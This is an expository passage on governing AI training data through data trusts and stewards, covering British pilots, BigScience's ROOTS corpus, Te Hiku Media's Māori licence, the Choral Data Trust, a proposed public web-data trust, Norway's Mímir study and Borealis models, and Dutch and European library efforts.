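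The remaining possible funders are governments and charitable foundations. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) based the case for public support on productivity and innovation, since markets alone may not produce useful data sharing. The institute suggested that governments or philanthropists might fund trusts for particular problems, such as climate change, or that trusts might even be made compulsory. Public money paid for the 2018–19 pilots, but there was no settled source of funds for running a trust year after year.

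### The second round of pilots

The next attempt followed Delacroix and Lawrence's model. In March 2022, the Data Trusts Initiative at the University of Cambridge announced two pilots with money from the McGovern Foundation. Gardner (2022) described the plans for both.

Two architects, Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, led one pilot, to set up a community data trust in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon. The trust was meant to help residents exercise their data rights and decide together how to use local data, for instance on health or the environment. The other pilot, the Born in Scotland Data Trust, was attached to a study of pregnant women and their children. Its leaders wanted participants, including young people, to have a say in how researchers used their medical and social data.

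Neither the Brixham project nor the Scottish one is known to have become a permanent trust. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) described the town's project as a year-long pilot. In January 2023, the University of Cambridge's web page *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care* still described the Brixham project as working to empower its community and the Scottish project as building infrastructure. Neither description mentions trustees ruling on a request for data. The page also named a third project, the General Practice Data Trust, for family doctors' records. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues were still considering the case for a charitable trust over such records in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2025).

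Work on data trusts elsewhere was also at an early stage. The Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, surveyed 45 practitioners and researchers for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit* presents the results alongside Aapti's review of the law in 11 jurisdictions, and describes a growing community of research and practice. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* notes that a law may give people rights over their data without making clear how they can delegate those rights to a trustee, a gap that affects the bottom-up model in particular.

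### What applies to a library's books

The wildlife pilot is the case most like a library corpus, because its pictures were training data from many holders and the animals in them had no data rights. The finding about camera and sensor data is awkward for supporters of gatekeeping, because material that its holders were willing to publish needed hosting more than trustees. The same is probably true of much public-domain text, since trustees are useful mainly when someone has a good reason to withhold material from some users.

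The bottom-up model suits libraries poorly, because such a trust can use only the rights its members already have. Nobody has rights to pool in a novel from 1850, because the author is dead, the copyright has expired, and readers never had a legal claim over the text. Living authors could pool their copyrights and bargain with AI developers. A trust that acted only for authors who had joined would avoid one of the faults for which Judge Chin rejected the Google Books settlement. But it would represent the authors, so libraries would have to negotiate with it too. Archives that hold letters or interviews involving living people are a better fit, since those people can have data rights of their own.

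Undivided loyalty is also hard to apply to a library, because an author may want payment, a reader may want free access, and the family that donated a collection may want privacy. Trustees who serve a charity's stated purpose, as at UK Biobank, can weigh these wishes more easily than trustees who must put one group first.

Libraries already have much of what the pilots lacked, including a collection, trained staff and an established purpose. But they usually hold the data themselves, so they aren't independent of the data holder. The Open Data Institute's design would keep a data holder from dominating decisions about access, whereas a library that needs a developer's money for scanning decides on that developer's request itself. The Choral Data Trust and a proposal for a public trust over training data both try to put separate trustees in charge, but they would also have to settle who pays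 them.

Burall and colleagues also asked what would happen if someone used a trust's data to justify an unpopular decision, such as closing a hospital, and doubted that the trust could escape responsibility. Trustees can ask an applicant for parking data how it plans to use the data, but a developer training a general-purpose model on a library's books cannot fully answer that question, because its customers will decide most of the uses later.

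## Three attempts to govern AI datasets through stewards

Three projects started with a model that somebody wanted to train and worked out rules for the text or recordings it needed, whereas the British pilots had started with a legal structure and looked for a use for it. BigScience, a research collaboration, designed a system of contracts for a multilingual language model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, wrote a licence to protect its recordings while it developed speech recognition. In the Choral Data Trust, singers from fifteen British choirs pooled their rights in recordings that two artists used to train singing models. A broader proposal from 2023 would put a public trust in charge of training data from the whole web.

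### BigScience's design

BigScience began in May 2021 as a one-year project to build and study a large language model in the open. More than a thousand people took part. They wanted a model comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-3 but trained on a better documented and more multilingual corpus. They trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a corpus called ROOTS.

One working group dealt with data governance. At the time, researchers usually shared a dataset by putting it online for anyone to copy. If someone later asked them to remove personal information, they could do so in their own version, but old copies might circulate for years. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing this free copying with a network of institutions bound by contracts, with six kinds of participant.

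- Rights-holders have legal rights over the text. A newspaper owns its articles, for example, and a person who posts on social media may have privacy rights.
- Providers bring text into the network. An archive could be a provider.
- Hosts store the text and give access to it. Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts in many countries, so that people who objected to the use of their data could deal with a nearby institution under a similar legal system.
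- Modelers train models on the text.
- Helpers are lawyers and advocacy groups, who advise on the law and speak for people whom the technology affects.
- The Data Stewardship Organization is the forum where representatives of all the others meet. It supplies standard licences and software but does not sign the agreements itself.

Two contracts bind the network's members. The first, between a provider and a host, sets out how others may use the text, for instance only for research. In return, the host may have to give the provider any cleaned or analysed version it makes. The second, between the host and a modeler, passes on the provider's conditions and forbids the modeler to share copies. It may also require the modeler to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period.

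Suppose a newspaper in Nairobi gives its archive to a Kenyan host for research only. A laboratory in Paris that wants to train on the archive must accept the same limit. If the host later removes an article at a private citizen's request, the laboratory's next copy will not include it. But a model already trained on the article will keep whatever it learned from it.

The BigScience design would pass restrictions from one party to the next to protect the people and institutions that supplied the text. Google's contracts with libraries had also passed restrictions along in this way, but to protect Google, which had paid for the scanning.

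Providers could write their own licences, and Jernite and colleagues gave a Māori data sovereignty licence as an example. Custom licences respect local wishes but make sources harder to combine, because a host with text from fifty providers might have to reconcile fifty sets of conditions. The stewardship organisation would therefore sort licences into types and publish rules for combining them. Jernite and colleagues reported that one of their most difficult problems was drafting agreements that satisfied the laws of every region involved.

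### What BigScience did in practice

The ROOTS corpus contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience participants chose and documented the sources of 62 percent of the text, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023). They held events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and compiled a catalogue of 252 sources. Employees of the British Library and the National Library of Norway were among the paper's co-authors.

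Participants nominated websites, but engineers took the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which required no agreement with the people who ran the sites. They searched for 614 web domains and obtained text from 539. After cleaning and removing duplicates, 147 of the team's 517 datasets came from these sites. A programming error also limited the code the team took from GitHub to software under one family of licences.

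The other 38 percent of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing collection of crawled web text. Laurençon and colleagues say they added it partly to make their model easier to compare with other large models, which had relied heavily on crawled text. They also needed more text, because the chosen sources supplied only about two thirds of the text required to make the best use of the project's computing budget. BigScience used OSCAR only in the 13 languages for which it could find native speakers to set the filters. These filters removed about 5 percent of the Basque documents and 49 percent of the Bengali ones.

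Storage also differed from the design, which would have left the text with hosts in many countries. The team gathered as much of the text as possible on the platform of the AI company Hugging Face, where the team could control access.

By March 2023, BigScience had finished BLOOM and made the model open to anyone. It had also released a large part of ROOTS to users who accepted its ethical charter, but was still working out how to release the rest while meeting each source's licence and governance needs.

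Two parts of the original plan survived. BigScience documented the datasets one by one, so the public can see which ones went into BLOOM, and people who knew the languages had a say in what to include. But their involvement could not make up for a shortage of text. English accounts for 30 percent of ROOTS, while the languages that Laurençon and colleagues class as African supplied 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.03 percent of the human-language text.

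### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and answers to the region's five tribes. It has kept recordings of its broadcasts since 1990. The recordings are valuable because the Māori language declined rapidly in the first half of the twentieth century and has few speakers today.

Te Hiku also found money for long-term work, which the British data trusts did not. Some came from claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. In 1986 the tribunal that hears these claims agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure, and Māori later claimed an interest in radio frequencies too. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) says that money from a claim over 4G phone frequencies paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research. The IBR's *Teaching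 the machines to speak* says that a government ministry funds Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year programme to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools.

The licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, which means guardianship. One of several versions of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* covers its transcription service and leaves guardianship of a recording with the person or group that submitted it. That guardian decides whether colleagues may use the recording and whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its software. The decision should follow *tikanga*, the customs that apply to the material. A recording of a funeral speech, for example, might call for more restraint than one of a weather report.

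The main condition for Te Hiku's own collection is that any use must benefit Māori. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations. A company that wanted the recordings for a general-purpose voice assistant would therefore need to offer more than a fee. The condition leaves a lot to Te Hiku's judgement, since people can disagree about what benefits Māori.

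Te Hiku first recorded elders, but it needed far more speech than they could supply, so it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori under the same licence. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing over 300 hours of speech with matching text. These figures come from *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, published by NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses. The promise of guardianship may have encouraged people to take part, but there was no campaign without that promise to compare against.

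The training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the software's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Te Hiku also changed to a newer type of model during this period, so the extra recordings don't account for all of the improvement.

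*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) gives the accuracy as 92 percent and cites a report that this was better than similar attempts by large technology companies. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (Telkom University, 2026) gives an accuracy of 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

### A model that Te Hiku held back

Te Hiku has applied its standards to its own software too. The software used to lose text from transcripts when a second person began to speak. A new version mostly fixed this and lowered the overall error rate, but the language specialists found that it was worse at transcribing people from the station's own region.

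Many native speakers there pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier versions of the model had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had trained the model to always write that sound as "h".

The specialists would not allow the release. The team added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which had recorded speakers from many regions, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. This solved the problem, and the error rate fell again. The specialists tolerated a different fault, confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences were still grammatical.

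This is unusually direct evidence that a steward can change how a model behaves. Te Hiku could do this because it controlled both the model and the recordings, and because its specialists worked alongside its engineers. A library that hands over files and doesn't observe the training could not have caught the mistake.

### Whisper and recordings from elsewhere

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone could download. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That was only 0.2 percent of the total but more than four times what the Kōrero Māori campaign had collected.

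Members of Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted, they asked where OpenAI had obtained its Indigenous recordings, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something new from them and release that to the world.

Te Hiku's licence could not settle the complaint because it binds only people who receive recordings on its terms, and OpenAI had gathered Māori speech from the web. Te Hiku can control its own archive, but it does not own the language, and other people have put Māori speech online. The complaint therefore rested on a moral claim that a community should decide what happens to its language, no matter who made the recording. Copyright law gives little support to such a claim.

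In the Hugging Face discussion *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori and then retrain Whisper without their language. Someone replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version and said where to find the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual model, people who had downloaded the original could have kept using it.

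Māori speakers arguably benefited from being included in Whisper. The Indigenous experts Chandran interviewed accepted that such tools can help preserve and revive a language, but they worried that taking recordings without consent could lead to abuse and distort the culture. Leoni and colleagues warn that software trained on poor data repeats grammatical errors, which matters more when many of its users are still learning the language.

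Te Hiku could not keep the Māori language out of other companies' models, but it did keep the recordings and specialists that made its own software better. Other Māori projects have followed a similar policy. In 2026, according to Telkom University, the people behind a new Māori voice model decided against releasing it publicly. They were discussing with three tribes how the tribes, rather than a university, could become its guardians. A Wellington company had donated a year of hosting and computing power.

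### The Choral Data Trust

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wanted to train AI models that could sing like a choir. They worked with Serpentine, a public art institution in London, on an exhibition called *The Call*, which opened in autumn 2024. They composed a book of songs and vocal exercises, then travelled around the United Kingdom to record fifteen community choirs singing from it. At each session, eight soloists wore their own microphones, and other microphones recorded the whole choir. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers from Stability AI helped train the models. The dataset holds 483 recordings.

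These singers had legal rights to pool, because British law gives performers rights over recordings of their performances. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes an agreement that combines those rights and sets conditions on who may use the recordings, for what purpose, and with what credit and payment. A second document lets the soloists, whose voices could identify them, appoint the trust to use their data protection rights on their behalf. Sylvie Delacroix's research centre at King's College London supported the work, and the arrangement is close to the trusts she and Lawrence had proposed.

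A company belonging to Serpentine holds these powers. The project's term for it is "trusted data intermediary". Its team consisted of Serpentine curators, lawyers and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, who was the choirs' main contact. Ding explained the training process in online meetings and then asked the singers what they wanted.

In a survey of more than 100 singers, only 4 percent were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their voices for the exhibition, but over 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would have hidden this difference. 92 percent of the singers wanted credit for their choir, while 34 percent wanted it for individuals. Some objected to calling their singing "data", which they found "dehumanising".

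The project then used Polis, a tool that lets people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike. About 90 percent of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who complied with a licence, and about 80 percent were interested in sharing it for non-commercial purposes if the choirs received credit. One group was relaxed about wider use, while two others were wary of public release and commercial projects. Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, and they may well have been those who cared most about the subject.

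### Who decides on a new request

The licence that Serpentine (2025) published that January reflects most of these preferences. It allows artistic, academic and private use but not commercial use. Users may not pass the recordings on or extract a soloist's voice. If they publish a model, they must let others reuse it on non-commercial terms. Serpentine can revoke the licence, and the user must then delete every copy of the dataset.

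The duty to delete covers the recordings but not models trained on them. The licence also states that it does not restrict anything a user could lawfully do without permission. If a court or parliament decided that developers may train on such recordings without permission, the ban on commercial training would lose much of its force, though Serpentine could still choose who receives the files.

A company that wants to use the dataset commercially must apply to Serpentine, which may refuse or set conditions. The licence does not require a vote of the choirs. The singers have influence through their own agreement with Serpentine and the preferences they expressed in 2024, but Serpentine, which commissioned the exhibition, handles new requests. It consults contributors more than most libraries do, though it is no more independent of the project it oversees.

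Few people seem to have tested these arrangements. Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* offers a preview of the recordings to users who leave contact details, but lists both complete versions as unavailable. The card has shown as few as 21 downloads in a month. There is no public example of the intermediary granting or refusing a commercial request, so it is hard to know how it would treat a large offer from a music company.

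Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) reports on the experiment and keeps the word "trust" in quotation marks. On the Future Art Ecosystems page *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the Serpentine team that ran the project acknowledges difficulties with shared decision-making and with the law. For Herndon and Dryhurst's later Berlin exhibition, *Starmirror*, visitors joined choirs on several Sundays to record what the host institution, KW (2025), called a public choral dataset, intended for training a Berlin AI choir.

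Herndon told Art Basel that if the experiment worked, the approach could scale to other kinds of data. The choirs were a favourable case, though, because the artists made the recordings for this purpose, knew every choir and could ask permission before anyone sang. A library with a million books would first have to find the rights-holders, many of whom are dead or unknown.

### A public trust for the whole web

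The Māori and choral projects controlled recordings that developers did not already have. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes similar control over text and images already online. It argues that one person who withholds a few pages has no bargaining power, because a model performs just as well without those pages, but that a body controlling most of the data could demand a great deal.

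Chan and colleagues proposed a national trust, in a country such as the United States or Britain, with a board that represented the public and reported to the legislature. The trust would collect text and images from the web and license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would go to people who contribute to shared knowledge and art, or who lose work to AI. Chan and colleagues compared this to a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs that supports musicians. The trust would also control human feedback, the ratings and examples that developers use in post-training. It could also require audits or restrict how companies offered their models to the public.

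This depends on developers using only the trust's data. Chan and colleagues did not think a ban on web scraping was feasible, because researchers and archives also need to scrape. Instead, they suggested three checks on developers who had agreed to the trust's terms.

The trust would hide secret pairs of phrases in its data to find out whether a developer had used it. Only a model trained on the data should respond to the first phrase of a pair with the second. The trust would also check whether the developer had added data of its own. It would ask for copies of the model's weights from many points during training and a record of the data used between those points, then repeat a few stretches of the training to see whether it got nearly the same weights. The company whose computers ran the finished model would compare it with a digital fingerprint of the model the trust had checked.

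Chan and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses. They did not know whether anyone could hide phrases that met all their requirements, and a developer might dilute the effect by changing how it trained its model. Repeating parts of the training would be expensive, and no version of that check had a formal guarantee against cheating. The fingerprint check requires an outside company to run the model, but some of the largest developers, including Google, have their own data centres.

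Developers would also need a reason to join. The trust could offer well-documented data and some protection from lawsuits, or a label like the Fair Trade mark for customers who cared. Chan and colleagues expected that some regulation would also be necessary. The 2025 fair use rulings have since weakened the case for joining voluntarily, at least in the United States, by making permission to train less valuable. Without a law requiring the trust's approval, a developer could keep using the web text it already had.

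Chan and colleagues also raised objections about power. AI companies might lobby or corrupt the trust's board. A government that paid for the trust might press it to approve a model for the intelligence services, or to remove embarrassing facts from the data. They suggested conflict-of-interest rules, outside oversight and a share of the royalties to make the trust financially independent. But they also considered a law that would transfer privately held data, such as Google's email and search records, to the trust. This would increase the danger, because a single public body would then hold an enormous amount of personal information, and anyone who captured it would gain far more than control over licences.

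Chan and colleagues also warned that models might learn to produce good training text, which would reduce the trust's bargaining power, and concluded that it might be best to set one up early. Developers have had several more years to copy the web since then. Unscanned books would give such a trust a stronger position, because developers cannot already have digital copies of them.

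## National libraries and national-language models

A public trust for training data would need text that developers cannot easily get elsewhere, and national libraries hold a lot of it. Many countries require publishers to give the national library a copy of whatever they publish, a rule known as legal deposit. For a small language, the resulting collection can be the largest body of writing in that language. Brygfjeld (2025) argued in *A National Library, Language Models and Recilience* that a few languages and cultures dominate today's large models, and that this endangers smaller languages and even the democracies that use them.

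Brygfjeld advises the National Library of Norway, which now trains and publishes models itself. The Dutch national library supplies text for a model that others are building and has proposed that European libraries pool their books.

### What Norway's library may do with its collection

Norwegian law makes the National Library responsible for collecting and preserving published material, as NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* explains. By 2025 the library had digitised 95 percent of its books and 85 percent of its newspapers. It had opened about half of the books and 79 percent of the newspapers to everyone.

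Legal deposit gives the library copies but not copyright, so it has signed a set of contracts. Under Nasjonalbiblioteket's template agreement with newspapers, *Avtale om digitalisering og bruk av (tittel avisnavn)* (2025), the library pays to create a digital archive that also serves as the newspaper's backup. Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers, has an agreement with the library for books published up to 2005. Anyone with a Norwegian internet address can read these books online but usually cannot download or print them, and the rights holders receive payment.

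The book agreement uses extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that represents many rights holders negotiates a deal and the law extends it to others who never joined. Norway's parliament made this rule in the Copyright Act. The Google Books settlement would also have covered owners who had not come forward, but Judge Chin objected that private parties should not make such a rule.

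The same act allows some research on language technology and data mining. Publishing a model for anyone to use goes beyond research, so the library needed new agreements before it could release models trained on protected text.

### The Mímir experiment

In late 2023, Norwegian rights holders' organisations told the government that they wanted compensation if developers trained models on their works. The culture ministry asked the national library to assess how valuable copyrighted text was for training models and to propose a payment scheme. The library worked with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology on the Mímir project. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

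The team assembled two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, older books, and newspapers that were out of copyright or whose publishers had already allowed their use in language technology. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers.

The team trained two models from random weights, one on each corpus. It trained two more from the weights of Mistral 7B, an open model that the French company Mistral AI had trained mainly on English. Starting from another model's weights is called a warm start. All four models had seven billion parameters and processed about 256 billion tokens, equal to about three passes through the base corpus or two through the extended corpus.

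To compare kinds of text, the researchers then made nine copies of the base model that started from random weights. They trained each copy on about 40 billion more tokens from a different selection of protected text. Finally, they trained the original four models to follow instructions, using nearly 5,000 examples that research assistants wrote. This made 17 models and took 270,000 hours of processor time.

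The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks covering nine skills. The tasks included judging whether a review was favourable, answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster, placing commas, correcting grammar, summarising news, and translating between English and the two written forms of Norwegian. Each skill was scored out of 100, for a maximum total of 900. The researchers counted each model's best result across several wordings of a question, which makes small differences less reliable.

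The base model scored 414.0 and the extended model 441.8, a gain of 6.7 percent. The nine selections had very different effects.

| Protected text added to the base model | Billions of words | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% |
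| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |

Training on newspapers raised the total score more than training on books with twice as many words. Almost all of the gain came from two skills. The score for Norwegian language, which covers grammar, commas and idioms, rose from 38 to 58, and translation rose from 42 to 53. On the other seven skills combined, the newspaper model scored slightly lower than the base model. Newspapers employ people to correct grammar and punctuation, which may explain the pattern.

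Training on fiction lowered the model's total score but made its language more varied. Few of the tests measure what a model might learn from novels, and de la Rosa and colleagues called for new tests of creative writing and plot. They described fiction as the only selection that reduced performance, but their detailed scores show a similar drop for translated books. Many translated books are novels, so the two results may have the same cause.

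One of the nine skills combined truthfulness with fairness, meaning a lack of bias against groups of people. The score rose from 53.5 to 56.5 with nonfiction and fell to 48 with either fiction or newspapers. This is the closest Mímir came to measuring values, but the combined score does not show which of the two qualities changed.

The design also makes it hard to credit the whole gain to protected text. To keep the balance of languages steady, the team had added about 15 billion words of foreign-language text and code to the extended corpus, which made up more than a third of the difference between the two corpora. The nine copies had also received more training than the base model, and the team did not train a control copy for the same extra amount on ordinary text. Comparisons between the nine copies are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the base model.

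For developers, the most important result is that the extended corpus made little difference when training started from Mistral's weights. The model scored 480.3 with the base corpus and 483.0 with the extended corpus, a difference of 0.6 percent that fell to about 0.1 percent after instruction training. Starting from Mistral added 66 points to the base model's score, while the extended corpus alone added 28.

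De la Rosa and colleagues suggested that Mistral might already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind made little difference, or that its undisclosed training data might have included similar material. In either case, the value of the protected text depended on the model's earlier training. The results gave developers training from scratch a good reason to pay for the text, but gave those adapting a strong foreign model much less reason to do so.

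### From the experiment to a payment scheme

The library had intended to publish the base corpus and the models trained on it, because the text came with permission to share it. Once the project's partners learned of the findings, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the older agreement on language-technology use. The team removed about a billion words of newspapers and trained replacement models. The publishers could keep their text out, but the new models performed as well as the originals. Chan and colleagues had described this weakness in withholding a small part of a corpus.

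Government support grew quickly after that. The culture ministry had given the library an extra 3 million kroner for language-technology infrastructure (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, 2024). In 2025 the library took on the new national role of providing free models in Norwegian and the Sámi languages, with money for computing and 10 to 12 more staff. The government also asked the library to negotiate with rights holders so that it could publish the models lawfully, according to its annual report (Nasjonalbiblioteket, 2026).

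The library and Kopinor signed a contract for newspapers on 19 December 2025. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) for 2026, and the amount then rises with consumer prices. If the library used as many newspaper documents as Mímir did, about 47 million, it would pay around one krone per document per year.

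The contract covers newspaper text that is at least a year old. It excludes pictures, magazines and the specialist press. The library chooses which newspapers to use, and it may publish general models but not ones designed to deliver news.

The library cannot give the corpus to anyone else on its own authority. A company that wants the text must first get permission from the rights holders, and the library then helps deliver the files. Publishers therefore decide who gets access to protected newspapers.

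Publishers can withdraw their work, but only from future training. Every three months they may also list articles for removal, for reasons such as privacy or defamation. Either side can end the contract from January 2028, but models that the library has already released will stay in circulation. The library can renegotiate or leave the contract if withdrawals make the remaining text unrepresentative of Norwegian newspapers.

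In MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026), the newspaper publishers' association announced that the first 45 million kroner was ready to pay out.

Licensing for AI training has moved more slowly for books than for newspapers. Forleggerforeningen, the book publishers' association, changed its statutes in 2025 so that Kopinor could negotiate with the library over AI training, according to its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Kopinor's summary of its agreements with the library lists none for training on books. Mímir's results are a weak argument for paying novelists based on test scores, but the newspaper contract sets a single annual sum that is not tied to any measured improvement, and a book agreement could do the same.

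### Borealis and its Google foundation

On 26 May 2026, the National Library of Norway (2026) released Borealis, the first models to use the licensed newspapers. They come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The library built them on Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets others download and adapt.

Each model size came in an open version and a full version. The two were trained the same way, except that the full version also used about 10,000 examples, made from licensed newspapers, of how to write headlines and opening paragraphs. The full models did slightly better on some measures, and the library expected larger differences only after pretraining on the licensed text.

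Another set of models followed on 10 August. According to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), the library had now used newspaper text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Sigma2, which provides the computing power, expected a Norwegian municipality to give pupils a homework chatbot within weeks. NbAiLab released a preview of a second-generation model, *Borealis 2 26B-A4B (Preview)* (2026), on 21 August.

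According to the agreement with Kopinor, Mímir established the "substantial value" of protected text. Mímir's results reasonably support this for models trained from scratch, but they showed almost no benefit when training started from an existing model, as it does for Borealis. The gain may be larger this time, since Borealis builds on Gemma rather than Mistral and the library may use the newspapers differently. If the library keeps releasing matched versions with and without the licensed text, anyone can measure what the newspapers contribute. Norway also had reasons to pay besides test scores, including respect for copyright and support for its press.

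Users must accept the conditions in the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), which Kopinor and the library negotiated along with the payment. Anyone may use the full models free of charge, even commercially, but may not deliberately recreate the training text or run a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers. These limits also apply to any model trained on Borealis's output to imitate it. The library acknowledges that the restrictions keep the licence from meeting the standard definition of open source.

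The library must watch for breaches, warn offenders and end their licences if they persist. That is a heavier duty than most libraries accept when they lend a book, and it will be hard to carry out once people have downloaded a model to their own computers.

The contract's preamble criticises the technology giants for building AI largely on the unlawful use of copyrighted works, but a later clause excludes any pretraining a base model received before the library adapted it. The library can therefore pay Norwegian newspapers for their text and use it to adapt a Google model without having to establish what Google trained the model on.

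*Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"), by the commentator Hans-Petter Nygård-Hansen (2026), appeared the day after the August launch. He called Borealis an important step towards Norwegian control of AI but thought it also showed how far the country was from real digital sovereignty. Training from scratch would give Norway more control, though Mímir's results suggest that the model would be considerably worse unless the library could find far more text and computing power.

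### The Dutch library and GPT-NL

GPT-NL is a government-backed Dutch language model. The national library of the Netherlands, the KB, supplies text to it. A disagreement about which text the library should supply became part of the argument over gatekeeping.

The KB gives GPT-NL only public-domain material. It restricts commercial use of copyrighted material because, as Dave Hansen understands it, publishers and the organisations that collect royalties demanded this in their agreements with the library. Hansen corrected the Authors Alliance essay that criticised library control, which had first said that the KB was withholding its major digital collections from commercial AI training while giving the same material to GPT-NL. That would have been a clear case of a library favouring a state project over companies.

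The correction is consistent with the mailing-list reply in which the KB curator Steven Claeyssens described the library's public-domain text as open to anyone. By that account, the KB treats GPT-NL and a private company alike, except where Google's time limits on its scans still apply. Rights holders restrict the use of newer text, and the library enforces the restriction for them.

GPT-NL deals with publishers directly. Its developers wanted a model that businesses could use, so they looked for text licensed for commercial use. They released much of it as a dataset that anyone can train on, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026). For their own model they added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under agreements with the national consortium of news publishers and other partners. This text is licensed only for the project and is not in the public dataset.

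A rival Dutch developer can therefore reuse the public part of the corpus but would have to approach the publishers for the rest. A rival in Norway would also need newspaper publishers to agree, but the library could then deliver the files.

Open release also helps projects far from the library that scanned the books. The GPT-NL dataset includes 7.5 billion English tokens from public-domain books at the Library of Congress in Washington.

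### A common supply of European books

In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) began a survey of text datasets and their relationship to commercial and non-commercial models. CENL's earlier *AI Survey 2025* (2025) covered AI in general and drew replies from 26 of 46 national libraries.

CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026) asked each library for one official response by 15 August. It defined a dataset as anything that allowed more than reading items one at a time, from a bulk download to a controlled arrangement for analysing text by computer. *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge, Kähler and colleagues, 2026) gave early results in September, and CENL plans a white paper on how libraries should create, govern and share such datasets.

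Interviews for a study of the proposed European Books Data Commons show that agreeing on a common policy would be hard. The KB and Europeana, a foundation that brings together Europe's digitised culture, commissioned the study from Open Future, which consulted eight libraries. Several wanted to set conditions on the use of their text, such as payment or limits on commercial use. Others would take part only if everyone could use public-domain books without restriction.

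Open Future also found that a shared service could require users to register, state their purpose and sign a contract that rules out commercial use. But the service could not reliably guarantee revenue or stop users from passing the text on, unless they worked inside a secure computing system that would be expensive to build.

The study therefore recommends starting with no conditions. Libraries would contribute scans of public-domain books, and the service would extract the text, remove duplicates, record how it had processed each book, and publish the result for anyone to download. A later stage could add restricted datasets, but only if libraries that insisted on restrictions promised enough books to justify the cost. The KB and its partners would stop acting as gatekeepers for public-domain books but would still control quality and documentation.

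Developers appear to want such books. Open Future cites an internal Anthropic document from October 2024 that became public during a lawsuit. Anthropic rated books as the most valuable written training data and was buying used copies to scan. About 90 percent of these were English-language fiction, because that was the cheapest to buy in bulk, and after several months each order contained fewer new titles. The company identified libraries as holding most of what it could not buy. Mistral AI has asked European policymakers for a central multilingual archive of public-domain works.

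But Open Future warns that old-fashioned language can make a model perform worse. It argues for using the books mainly because of the knowledge they contain and because developers lack enough text in some languages. For those reasons, French, German and Dutch books would be useful even if a model learned little about modern style from them.

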